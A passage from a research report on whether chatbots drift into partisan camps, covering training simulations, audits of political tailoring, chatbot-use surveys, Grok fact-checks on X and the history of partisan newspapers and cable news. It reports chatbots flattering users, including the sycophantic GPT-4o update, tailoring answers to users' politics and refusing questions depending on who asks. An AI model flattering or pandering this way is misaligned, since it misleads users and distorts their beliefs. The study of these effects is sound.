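They first confirmed that the copies differ more when each receives more feedback from its own audience. The copies differed on 20.6 percent of new questions with 10 simulated users per question, and on 32.9 percent with 50. The researchers then used 20 simulated users per question and replaced varying shares of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The copies differed on 31.9 percent of questions when none of the feedback was replaced, 16.9 percent when half was, and 3.8 percent when all of it was.

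The last figure is also a rough estimate of the effect of chance, because by then both copies were learning from the same population. Chance therefore explains little of the 31.9 percent in this model, but it may explain most of the similarly small differences seen in the larger models after gentle training.

A company could do some of this alone. If 90 percent of the people rating its model were Democrats, it could count each Republican's rating nine times. But it would have to know or guess its users' politics, which many users would dislike. The company could also test each update on several simulated audiences before releasing it, as the researchers suggest, and reject any update whose effect depends too much on who supplied the ratings.

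Pooling ratings between rival companies is harder because ratings are valuable data and companies want their products to differ. The researchers propose shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards and independent audits, none of which would require companies to hand over raw user data. These measures might appeal to a developer whose model was drifting by accident. They would have little appeal for a company such as Gab, because full pooling would remove the conservative slant it advertises.

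Someone would also have to decide whose opinions go into the pool. A sample of the whole population gives the largest groups the most influence, and the majority can be wrong or unfair to a minority. The researchers want this decision to be public and open to challenge. At present, a model's political feedback may depend on who happens to rate its answers.

### A simulation of the whole loop

The experiments on choice and training each cover a single step. To see what could happen over many rounds, the researchers built a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. Each user has a fixed political position *x* between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4. Each model has a position *z* that starts close to zero.

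In every round, each user chooses a model. The appeal of a model to a user is

*U* = −α|*x* − *z*| + ρ

where |*x* − *z*| is the political distance between them, and α is how much users care about it. The bonus ρ applies only to the model the user chose last time, and the main runs set it to zero. The chance of choosing a model is proportional to *e* raised to the power *U*, so users usually pick a nearby model but sometimes pick a distant one.

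Each model then moves towards its audience:

new *z* = *z* + η(*f* − *z*) − λ*z*

Here *f* is the average feedback from the model's users, which reflects their positions plus random noise. In each round, the model moves a fraction η, called its responsiveness, of the way towards its audience. The last term, which the researchers call regularization, pulls every model back towards a common centre with strength λ.

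Suppose a model always has an audience that is 90 percent conservative and 10 percent liberal. The average feedback is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The model stops moving when the two pulls balance, so that η(*f* − *z*) = λ*z*, which gives

*z* = η*f* / (η + λ)

With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the model settles at about 0.27, close to its audience's average. If λ rises to 0.05, it settles at 0.16, halfway between its audience and the centre. With a 60/40 audience, which is closer to what the companion experiment found, *f* falls to 0.08 and the model settles at about 0.07 with the lower λ and 0.04 with the higher. The simulated models typically start about that far from the centre by chance, so a fixed audience of this kind would hardly pull them apart.

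But audiences in the simulation change as the models move. With α = 4, a conservative at 0.4 choosing between models at −0.05 and 0.05 picks the nearer one 60 percent of the time. If the models move out to −0.27 and 0.27, that rises to about 90 percent. A 90/10 audience would hold the models at those positions, so the split can sustain itself once it gets that far.

Whether it gets that far depends on the numbers. With only two models and every user at exactly −0.4 or 0.4, a small initial difference grows only if

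0.4α > 1 + λ/η

With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, differences between models grow only if α is above 3. If models respond only as much as they did to the gentler training (η of about 0.018), α has to be nearly 4. With η = 0.05 and the stronger pull to the centre (λ = 0.05), it has to be above 5. The researchers calculate from the companion experiment that α could be from about 1 to 4, depending on the task and how large a political difference people perceive between models. Their main runs use 4, the top of that range.

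The full simulation behaved in much the same way, with plausible settings on both sides of the boundary. Where the spiral occurred, chance differences at the start largely determined where the models ended up. Their initial and final positions had a correlation of 0.974, so a model that began slightly to the right almost always ended up on the right. The models separated more when users were loyal to the last model they had used.

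In one check, the researchers let users choose between models as usual but gave each model ratings from randomly selected users. The models then barely separated. So in this simulation, sorting users isn't enough to pull the models apart, and each model must also learn from its own audience.

Simulated users choose only on politics and habit, but real users may tolerate a chatbot's politics because it writes better code, or their employer may choose for them. The simulation also assumes that people notice political differences between models, which is the step with the least evidence. The researchers suggest offering partisans the paired copies from the training test, without labels, to see which they prefer, but nobody has done this. If users couldn't tell the copies apart, the loop would stop at that step unless a journalist or politician told them which model was which.

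### When users' approval changed ChatGPT

Developers disclose little about how they use ratings, but one episode shows that users' preferences can change a major chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and people soon complained that it had become too agreeable. It echoed users' assumptions and moods instead of challenging them. OpenAI acknowledged the problem within days and withdrew the update, as Hall recounts in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. The company said it would rely less on short-term feedback and on guesses about what users wanted, which implies that both had contributed to the problem.

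This supports only part of the spiral. User approval changed a model that millions of people were using, so the second step isn't confined to small models and simulated voters. But the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic towards everybody and didn't move it towards either party. One would expect this when people of all opinions reward agreement.

OpenAI also caught the problem quickly because it was blatant. A model that became slightly more liberal with each update would probably attract fewer complaints, especially if most of its users were liberals who approved of the change.

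### One model that answers each side differently

The GPT-4o episode suggests that models don't have to diverge to please partisan audiences. A developer with a mixed audience can please both sides with a single model that gives each side the answers it likes.

Törnberg and colleagues tried to train this behaviour by using equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback and stating the user's party in every example. Afterwards, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19 to 24 percent of new questions. Qwen did so on only 3 to 4 percent, and GPT-OSS was inconsistent. Mistral had been the hardest model to split into two partisan copies, and Qwen the easiest. Models might therefore tailor their answers instead of drifting apart, though one run of each of three models is weak evidence.

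Commercial chatbots already tailor some of their answers to the user. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers. Each scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The questions covered abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza.

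All the systems adapted to the user's opinion on pizza, so they were all capable of it. On abortion they behaved very differently:

- OpenAI's GPT took positions and matched them to the user's politics.
- Google's Gemma refused to take a position with almost anyone.
- Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and with hardly anyone else, but did not shift towards their views.
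- Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever was asking. Grok was the exception, conceding the most to climate sceptics. It also adapted its answers on gun control to users who had discussed only abortion, apparently because it had inferred their wider politics.

Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Tailoring therefore doesn't necessarily keep both sides on one model. A model that accommodates only one party could encourage the sorting that begins the spiral.

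*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT and Grok responded to longer political arguments. A DeepSeek model played five characters, ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, and argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming the characters' ideologies. The chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations.

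That range probably overstates what happens in ordinary use. The characters were instructed to win the argument, and one measure of agreement was DeepSeek's own judgment that it had succeeded. The ChatGPT model was GPT-4o, already old when the researchers ran the test in early 2026. Answers about facts also shifted less than opinions. Grok's confidence that the 2020 election was secure varied with the character, but its average stayed at roughly 80 or more out of 100.

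Some of the tailoring was unrelated to political persuasion. ChatGPT recommended health-food restaurants to the most left-wing character two to three times as often as to the others. Bisbee and colleagues suspect that the models had learned stereotypes about liberals and conservatives from their training text. If so, a model could treat the parties differently even if its developer never used a political rating.

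### Small effects and moderate answers

Models tailor their answers much less with real accounts than in scripted arguments. In the Princeton study, ChatGPT's memory moved answers only slightly towards the user's party. In one example from the Algorithms+Elections Project, an Ohio Republican who cared about drug prices asked how to vote in the Senate race. The AI judges rated the answer as favouring the Democrats with memory off and neither side with memory on, so moving towards a user's party can sometimes bring an answer closer to neutral.

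Other evidence suggests that chatbots moderate people's politics. A newspaper column excerpted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* reports an analysis in which Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All four led hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions, even after the analysis accounted for the chatbots' slight tendency to flatter users and for partisans using different platforms. If so, two groups using different chatbots might end up closer together than they began, though each would lean towards its own side of the centre.

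The harm from tailoring also depends on whether people know about it. In Egorov and Sonin's economic model, an AI adviser's objective is to be accurate but also to make the user feel good, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can discount the tilt, although they still learn less than from a blunt adviser. Users who don't expect it mistake agreement for information, and their political preferences distort their beliefs about facts. Under Hall's proposal, users would choose a viewpoint openly, so more of them would expect the tilt.

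One model can serve both parties by tailoring its answers or by giving the balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested. With balanced answers, everybody can see the same text and argue about it. But approval of these answers fell when users asked angry, loaded questions, and those are the questions where agreeing with the user would most improve the ratings a model learns from.

For shared safety norms, one model that tailors its politics looks less dangerous than two models that drift apart, because its users still depend on the same developer, pre-release tests and safety framework. But whether Claude would answer questions about abortion at all varied with the user's politics, and a tester who always posed as a neutral stranger would have missed this. If refusals of dangerous requests varied in the same way, standard safety tests could miss that too. The firm answers on Nazism are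 mildly reassuring. Testers could check directly by repeating their harmful requests while posing as a conservative, a liberal and someone who never mentions politics.

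## Which chatbots partisans use, trust and believe

Participants in the paid model-choice experiment chose among four AI systems. Outside the experiment, people tend to use whichever chatbot they have heard of or their employer pays for, which in the United States is most often ChatGPT.

### The same leading products

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use a chatbot. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats said they did, counting independents who lean towards each party (*Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Of all adults, 44 percent used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI, 8 percent Grok and 6 percent Claude.

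These figures limit how far partisans can have sorted into different chatbots. Republicans made up 45 percent of the weighted sample, so even if every Grok user were a Republican, only about 18 percent of Republicans would use Grok. By the same reasoning, at most about 12 percent of Democrats use Claude.

EMI Research Solutions (2025), a survey firm, found that 56 percent of Republicans, 51 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of independents had used ChatGPT in the previous 30 days. The AI products it compared ranked in much the same order in each group. The small Republican lead may not be real, because the firm recruits people from several commercial panels, and ChatGPT use ranged from 36 percent in one panel to 71 percent in another. But if the figures are roughly right, ChatGPT has about as many Republican users as Democratic ones.

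The spiral that Törnberg and colleagues describe requires chatbots to have politically lopsided audiences, and the most popular chatbot doesn't seem to have one. Grok and Claude are more likely to have partisan audiences, but far fewer people use them. As long as both parties depend on OpenAI and Google, they share an interest in how carefully those companies test their models.

Polls about general use could still miss some partisan sorting, because many people use more than one chatbot. A Republican might ask ChatGPT for recipes and Grok about immigration. Political use is fairly rare, though. In October 2026, just before the midterms, only 8 percent of adults, or about one in six chatbot users, said they were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

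Where Democrats and Republicans do use AI differently, politics may not be the reason. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, analysed a Gallup panel of American workers and found that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for education, and it reversed when they also accounted for occupation and industry. Democrats more often have jobs in which AI is useful.

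The same could be true of brands. If Claude were popular with programmers, and programmers leaned Democratic, Claude's users would lean Democratic even if none of them had chosen it for its politics. A poll that reported each brand's users by party would need similar adjustments before anyone could call a partisan difference between brands political sorting.

### Trust in the industry and in a company

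A person may distrust the AI industry but think well of one company in it and believe an answer from another company's chatbot. Surveys about "trust in AI" often measure only trust in the industry.

Distrust of the industry became partisan recently. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful gap. The share for all adults was 59 percent both times, so the parties seem to have moved in opposite directions.

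Opinions of the government changed more. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 percent. Trump returned to office in between, so people were probably judging the administration as much as its AI policy. This complicates shared safety evaluations, because the main American testing centre is part of a government that most Democrats and most Republicans doubt.

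The best comparison of individual companies is the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known companies by their reputation with the American public. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also had growing gaps in the same direction. Anthropic, which was new to the poll, had a gap of only 1 point. It ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

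These reputations don't match the slant of the companies' models. Several testers have found OpenAI's models to be among the most left-leaning, yet Republicans think better of the company than Democrats do. Democrats and Republicans rated Anthropic almost equally, even though Trump had denounced it as "woke" less than three months before the newspaper reported the poll.

Democrats may have cooled on OpenAI because of its Pentagon agreement, which prompted the campaign to leave ChatGPT. But their views of Nvidia and Meta shifted too, so the cause is probably broader, such as the industry's closeness to the administration or worries about work. In the same poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Bloom and Makridis also found a new 4.2-point partisan gap in how workers see the risk of losing their jobs to AI.

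The Washington Times reported that 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans. Its claim that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies therefore goes too far. Democrats use chatbots as much as Republicans do, despite their distrust.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

The clearest evidence of sorting outside the laboratory comes from X, where users can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers about 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. According to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a September 2026 revision of the study counts 1,555,275.

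People who asked Grok for fact-checks on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity. X's political mix can't explain the difference, because both chatbots' accounts are on the platform. Users seem to respond to each chatbot's public image, and Perplexity's apparently persisted after its deal with Trump Media became public during data collection.

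Users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Grok's users were largely Republican, but its brand evidently didn't prevent it from rating Republican posts this way. Renault and colleagues note that earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people.

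The choice of chatbot could still affect the answer. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

Neither chatbot agreed reliably with human fact-checkers, but the humans often disagreed with each other too. In the first version of the study, which covered 100 posts, Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the humans agreed with each other 64 percent of the time. In the revised version, which covered 188 posts, Grok agreed with the humans 57.9 percent of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. The raters could choose only "true", "false" or "uncertain", so agreement this low suggests that many posts had no obvious verdict.

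Wack and Warren studied a later sample of 47,899 requests to Grok, from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it called the post true 51.4 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply confirming people's doubts. But only 30.4 percent of its answers named or linked to a source. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which leaves readers little basis for judging the answer except their opinion of Grok.

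X also has a shared system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and rate each other's work. A correction appears under a post only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful, and then everyone sees the same text. Of the 29,294 questioned posts that Wack and Warren compared with the notes, only 968 (3.3 percent) displayed a note. Grok gave at least 30,390 answers about the full set of posts.

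Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes, X's shared fact-checking system. In a working paper described by the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok was added to X to project participation in the three months after. The numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell short of the projection. Renault and his colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes, but they don't claim that Grok caused it.

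If Grok did cause the decline, X is replacing a check that requires agreement across political lines with one that appeals mainly to one side. The old check reached few posts, though, and its rules still don't allow X to display a note confirming that a post is accurate.

### Believing a chatbot from the other side

People may avoid a chatbot because of its politics and still believe what it tells them. Renault and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew which model had written the fact-check, their responses divided along party lines for Grok, though not for Perplexity.

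This result bears on the effect of a chatbot's name, a question Stray and colleagues left open when they hid the models' names from the people rating political answers. When a chatbot has a strong political brand, its name can affect how people of different parties receive the same information.

Two experiments by He and colleagues had more hopeful results. In the first, 412 people used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. In the second, 293 people chose one of the two, usually the one closer to their own politics. Each participant rated eight political headlines from 1 (complete distrust) to 5 (complete trust), then asked a chatbot at least one question about each headline before rating that headline again. Half the headlines were true, and the researchers also balanced them by which party each headline favoured.

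The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

| Headline and verdict | People used both chatbots | People chose one |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

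Correct verdicts moved people in the right direction even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to theirs. The chatbot's political distance made a clear difference only when a true headline was also far from the participant's politics. Trust then rose less if the participant saw the chatbot as distant, and more if it seemed closer to the middle. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

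Chatbots' mistakes also persuaded people. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about one point, roughly as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. People were more resistant when a chatbot endorsed a false headline, but they still moved towards believing it.

The two chatbots ran on the same underlying model, but the left-leaning one correctly labelled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 percent. He and colleagues attribute accuracy partly to the websites each chatbot could search. People who picked the right-leaning chatbot for its politics therefore got a slightly less accurate fact-checker and tended to believe it anyway.

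Both chatbots probably performed better than many commercial products would, because the researchers told them to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, whatever their political instructions. In an earlier study they cite, ChatGPT without web search labelled only 15 percent of true headlines as true, and its answers did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones.

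The experiments may also exaggerate how much people trust chatbots. Participants had to consult one about every headline and then rate the headline again immediately, when they may have felt some pressure to change their rating. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. But trust in the headlines rose after "true" verdicts and fell after most "false" ones, so people were responding to the answers and not just to being asked twice.

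Brand may explain why Grok divided people and the chatbots in these experiments mostly didn't. Those chatbots had a list of news outlets but no history and no famous owner. Someone who dislikes Elon Musk has a reason to resist Grok before reading its answer.

An AI fact-checker without a partisan reputation might reach people whom human fact-checkers can't. Hegemann (2025) found in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* that AI checks can do more than traditional ones to stop Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans. That advantage could disappear if people came to associate the AI with the other party.

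### The Financial Times simulation

If people believe chatbots from either side, it matters where the chatbots lead them. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) describes a Financial Times column of 28 March 2026 in which John Burn-Murdoch reported that Grok, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all drew committed partisans towards moderate positions. His analysis used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

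No committed partisans took part. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the column in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch used language models to play the users. He told half of them what to believe, based on the survey, and had them discuss politics with the chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as

new opinion = 0.8*u* + 0.2*c*

where *u* is the user's original position and *c* is the chatbot's. The formula assumes that every conversation moves the user a fifth of the way towards the chatbot.

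Suppose positions run from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). A hardliner at −1 who talks to a chatbot at −0.3 ends up at −0.86, and one at 1 who talks to a chatbot at 0.3 ends up at 0.86. Both become more moderate, but under the simulation's formula, any chatbot less extreme than its user would have this effect. A real hardliner might ignore the chatbot or argue with it, which the formula doesn't allow. So the simulation supports the narrower claim that mainstream chatbots express less extreme opinions than hardliners do.

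The same formula can push moderates apart. If one user starts at −0.1 and another at 0.1, and each talks to the chatbot on their own side, they end up at −0.14 and 0.14, and the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.28. This fits the column's finding that Grok moved most people to the right while the other three chatbots moved most people slightly to the left. If people chose chatbots by party, those at the extremes might move closer together while the much larger group in the middle moved apart.

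Rosen-Birch also objects to the 20 percent figure. Burn-Murdoch based it on a study of how far chatbots can shift people's opinions when researchers instruct them to persuade, which most chatbots aren't trying to do in an ordinary conversation. In experiments by He and colleagues, real people did change their minds after talking to a chatbot, but about whether to trust a headline. People might be much less willing to change their minds about abortion.

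His objection that the column left out sycophancy is weaker. In the extract on The Living Library, a website about governance, Burn-Murdoch says the moderating effect remained even when the chatbots knew a user's politics. It is still fair to ask whether simulated users provoke as much flattery as real ones.

Burn-Murdoch's finding about conspiracy theories doesn't depend on the formula. The chatbots almost never agreed with claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, although people who post on social media believe such things more often than the general public does. So for now, people who use different chatbots may get much the same answer on some disputed facts. An operator can change that quickly, as Grok's "white genocide" replies showed in May 2025.

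## Partisan newspapers and cable news

American news went from mostly partisan to mostly independent between 1870 and 1920, then moved part of the way back after the 1980s. Economists and political scientists have studied both changes. They have also measured how partisan cable channels affect their viewers, including whether viewers follow safety advice that a channel's hosts attack.

### How newspapers became independent

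In 1870, 89 percent of the daily papers that covered politics in large American cities declared a party affiliation, according to *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006). Politicians rewarded friendly papers with printing contracts and with jobs such as postmaster. Fifty years later, most big-city papers called themselves independent.

| | 1870 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of big-city dailies that were independent | 11% | 62% |
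| Independents' share of big-city circulation | 26% | 73% |
| Cities with a daily paper but no independent one | 78% | about 15% |
| Daily newspaper subscriptions nationwide | 2.6 million | 33 million |

The figures for 1920 count papers listed as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democrat" as independent. Without those, only 40 percent of the dailies were independent.

A newspaper can call itself independent and still be biased, so Gentzkow and colleagues looked at what the papers printed. In the 1850s the word "slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as the neutral word "January", and by the 1920s only a thirtieth as often.

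They also compared coverage of two corruption scandals that embarrassed Republican administrations. When the Crédit Mobilier bribery story broke in 1872, many Republican papers left out the damaging early news, then printed it with attacks on the people who had revealed it. One called the story a libel "invented by knaves". During the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, Republican papers no longer made such attacks but still held back some stories, which most city residents could by then read in an independent paper. Readers were better informed mainly because they had these alternatives, since the partisan papers had improved only a little.

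### Why independence paid

Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change with a simple model of a publisher who has a story that hurts the publisher's own party. Printing it attracts *C* extra readers. Each reader brings in *a* in advertising and costs *c* in paper and ink. The story's political value is *θ*, which is negative if it hurts the party, and *r* measures how much the publisher cares about politics or earns from politicians. The publisher prints the story if

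*C*(*a* − *c*) + *rθ* > 0

Suppose burying the story is worth $50 to the publisher, and each extra reader it brings in yields one cent of profit. If the story would bring in 1,000 extra readers, printing it earns only $10, so the publisher buries it. If it would bring in 10,000, printing it earns $100, so the publisher prints it, even though its politics haven't changed.

Commercial conditions for newspapers improved between 1870 and 1910. The real price of newsprint fell from 25 cents a pound in 1870 to 5 cents in 1910, largely because manufacturers learned to make paper from wood pulp instead of rags. Advertising rose from half of newspapers' income in 1880 to 64 percent in 1910. Cities grew, and the number of city residents who bought a newspaper also rose.

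These changes happened together, so it's hard to say which mattered most. Independent papers did gain more ground in cities that grew faster, and Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that population growth would account for about a third of the rise in independents' share of circulation. Until 1910, start-ups added about three times as many independents as conversions did. Party papers switched in large numbers only in the 1910s.

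### The return of partisan outlets

From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed radio and television stations to cover controversial political issues and present contrasting views. The justification was partly that the airwaves have room for only a few stations, so the market couldn't be relied on to carry every argument. Critics said many stations responded by avoiding controversy. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that the Federal Communications Commission repealed the rule in 1987 with President Reagan's help, arguing in part that Americans by then had an enormous choice of news sources.

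The timing suggests that cable did more to make television partisan than the repeal of the Fairness Doctrine, which people often blame. Fox News launched in 1996, nine years after the repeal, on cable systems that didn't use the scarce airwaves. MSNBC also launched in the mid-1990s, and for its first ten years it had hosts from across the political spectrum. According to Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, it turned left only around 2006, as a business strategy, and later adopted the slogan "Lean Forward". They measured the channels' slant from transcripts and found that MSNBC tracked CNN closely until the switch and then moved away from it. The repeal may have made more difference to talk radio, which does use the airwaves.

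Cable also changed the economics of news. A city newspaper in 1920 made money by appealing to nearly everyone in town, but a national cable channel could do well with a small share of viewers because the country was so large.

### Why rivals may slant more than their audiences want

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, show how competition can increase slant. In the newspaper model above, bias comes from publishers, and a bigger market reduces it. In theirs, it comes from readers who enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. A reader's satisfaction with a paper is

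*U* = *u* − *χs*² − *φ*(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *u* is the basic value of having a paper and *P* is its price. The news as printed, *n*, equals the facts *d* plus a slant *s*. The second term says that readers dislike slant as such, and the third that they dislike news far from their own belief *b*. The slant that suits a reader best is

*s* = *φ*(*b* − *d*) / (*χ* + *φ*)

If the two dislikes are equally strong (*φ* = *χ*), the reader's favourite paper prints something halfway between the facts and the reader's belief. If readers want only accuracy (*φ* = 0), papers don't slant at all.

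Suppose that beliefs about the economy are spread evenly from −1 (gloomy) to 1 (cheerful), and the facts are at 0. A single paper that wants to sell to everyone reports the economy at 0. Two rival papers report it at −0.75 and 0.75. The gloomiest reader would prefer −0.5 and the most cheerful 0.5, so both papers slant the news more than even their most extreme readers want.

Competing papers slant their news in different directions to avoid a price war. Two similar papers have to undercut each other to win readers. If they move apart, each loses some appeal to readers in the middle but can charge more, because its own readers would dislike the other paper. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that a single owner of two papers would face no such competition. The owner would still slant each paper to suit its readers, but not beyond the views of the most extreme ones.

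Competition also doesn't reduce slant when all readers share the same prejudice. Both papers slant towards it, and competition only lowers the price. When readers disagree, however, papers on opposite sides each leave out the facts that favour the other. Since papers in the model slant only by omission, someone who reads both gets all the facts.

### Fox News and votes

*The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compares towns that had Fox News on cable by the 2000 election with towns that didn't, since local cable companies added the channel at different times. Comparing viewers with non-viewers wouldn't isolate Fox's influence, because conservatives choose Fox. Between 1996 and 2000, Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox. This implies that Fox persuaded 3 to 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is counted.

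Their data had a serious flaw. Martin and Yurukoglu found that nearly 40 percent of the places recorded as not having Fox News in 2000 did have it. With better data, the same method still gives a gain, but a smaller one of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Once almost every cable system carried Fox, researchers needed another source of variation, and Martin and Yurukoglu used channel numbers. People flicking through channels tend to stop at the earlier ones, so they watch Fox more if it is on channel 25 than on channel 65. Cable companies often gave new channels whatever slot was free, so Fox's number had little to do with local politics. It didn't predict how an area had voted before Fox existed or how much the area's satellite subscribers, who had a different line-up, watched Fox.

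A better channel position added about 2.5 minutes of Fox News viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of the channel position. The same test for MSNBC gave an estimate near zero, but with wide uncertainty.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of the whole market and estimated that, without Fox, the Republican presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The later figures are very large, and they depend on assumptions about how viewers' opinions build up over the years, so they deserve less confidence than the result for channel numbers. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the swings were larger than the researchers had expected, but also that polarisation among the public had risen only modestly. Both can be true because a channel can change close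 elections by shifting many people's opinions slightly.

In the model, people watch a channel they like, their views shift towards the channel's, and they come to like it more. Törnberg and colleagues describe a similar loop for chatbots, except that the product changes instead of the audience.

Fox was also much more conservative than would have maximized its audience. Its owners may have cared about politics as well as money. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model could also explain this, because in it an outlet can make more money by differing from its rivals than by attracting a larger audience. There are too few cable news channels to test whether owners' politics affect a channel's slant.

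### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In a 2020 experiment, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find regular Fox viewers who rarely watched CNN or MSNBC. They randomly chose some of these viewers to earn $15 an hour for watching CNN for four weeks. Participants were paid only if they passed quizzes about what had aired, the researchers told Picot in an interview in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. According to the *Yale Alumni Magazine*, 763 viewers took part, 304 of them in the paid group.

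Nearly all the participants were Trump supporters who disliked CNN and had heard Trump attack it for years, but those who switched to CNN still learned from it. They were 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their feelings towards Trump cooled by 3 points, apparently on the usual 100-point scale. They also became more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. Their votes in November didn't change.

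Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to *partisan coverage filtering*, in which a channel reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out the others. CNN spent more time on the president's failures over COVID-19, and Fox spent more on his diplomatic agreements in the Middle East. Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed this kind of slanting by omission. The published version, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025), stresses that a month of unwelcome news did not make people more partisan.

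People learned from the other side's channel while they were paid to watch it. Kalla told the magazine that most went back to Fox afterward and that many of the changes appear to have faded, though the later data are inconclusive.

### How many people have one-sided news diets

Strong effects on viewers matter less if few people watch. About one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month (Broockman and Kalla, 2025, *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*). One in five registered Republicans watches at least eight hours of Fox, and about 15 percent of Democrats watch that much MSNBC and CNN (Lempinen, 2023).

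Most people in both parties watch less than eight hours of partisan cable news a month, or about 16 minutes a day. Those who watch more still number in the tens of millions, and they matter more than their share suggests. Roughly a quarter of Republican primary voters watch more than eight hours of Fox a month, which gives them a large say in choosing the party's candidates.

Relatively few of these partisan viewers also watch the other side's channels. But about a third of a partisan channel's viewers aren't aligned with its party, so the channel could still persuade them. Television news habits are more partisan and more persistent than online ones, according to research that Broockman and David Rothschild of Microsoft Research presented at an event described by PolitiFact. Chatbot use may be closer to the online pattern, since people can switch between chatbots in seconds.

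### Cable news and COVID-19 advice

The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic were the closest thing in media history to a test of shared safety norms. Health experts asked everyone, whatever their politics, to stay at home. Staying home protected other people as much as the person who did it, and it worked only if most people went along. Some hosts on the country's most-watched cable news channel told viewers that the danger was exaggerated.

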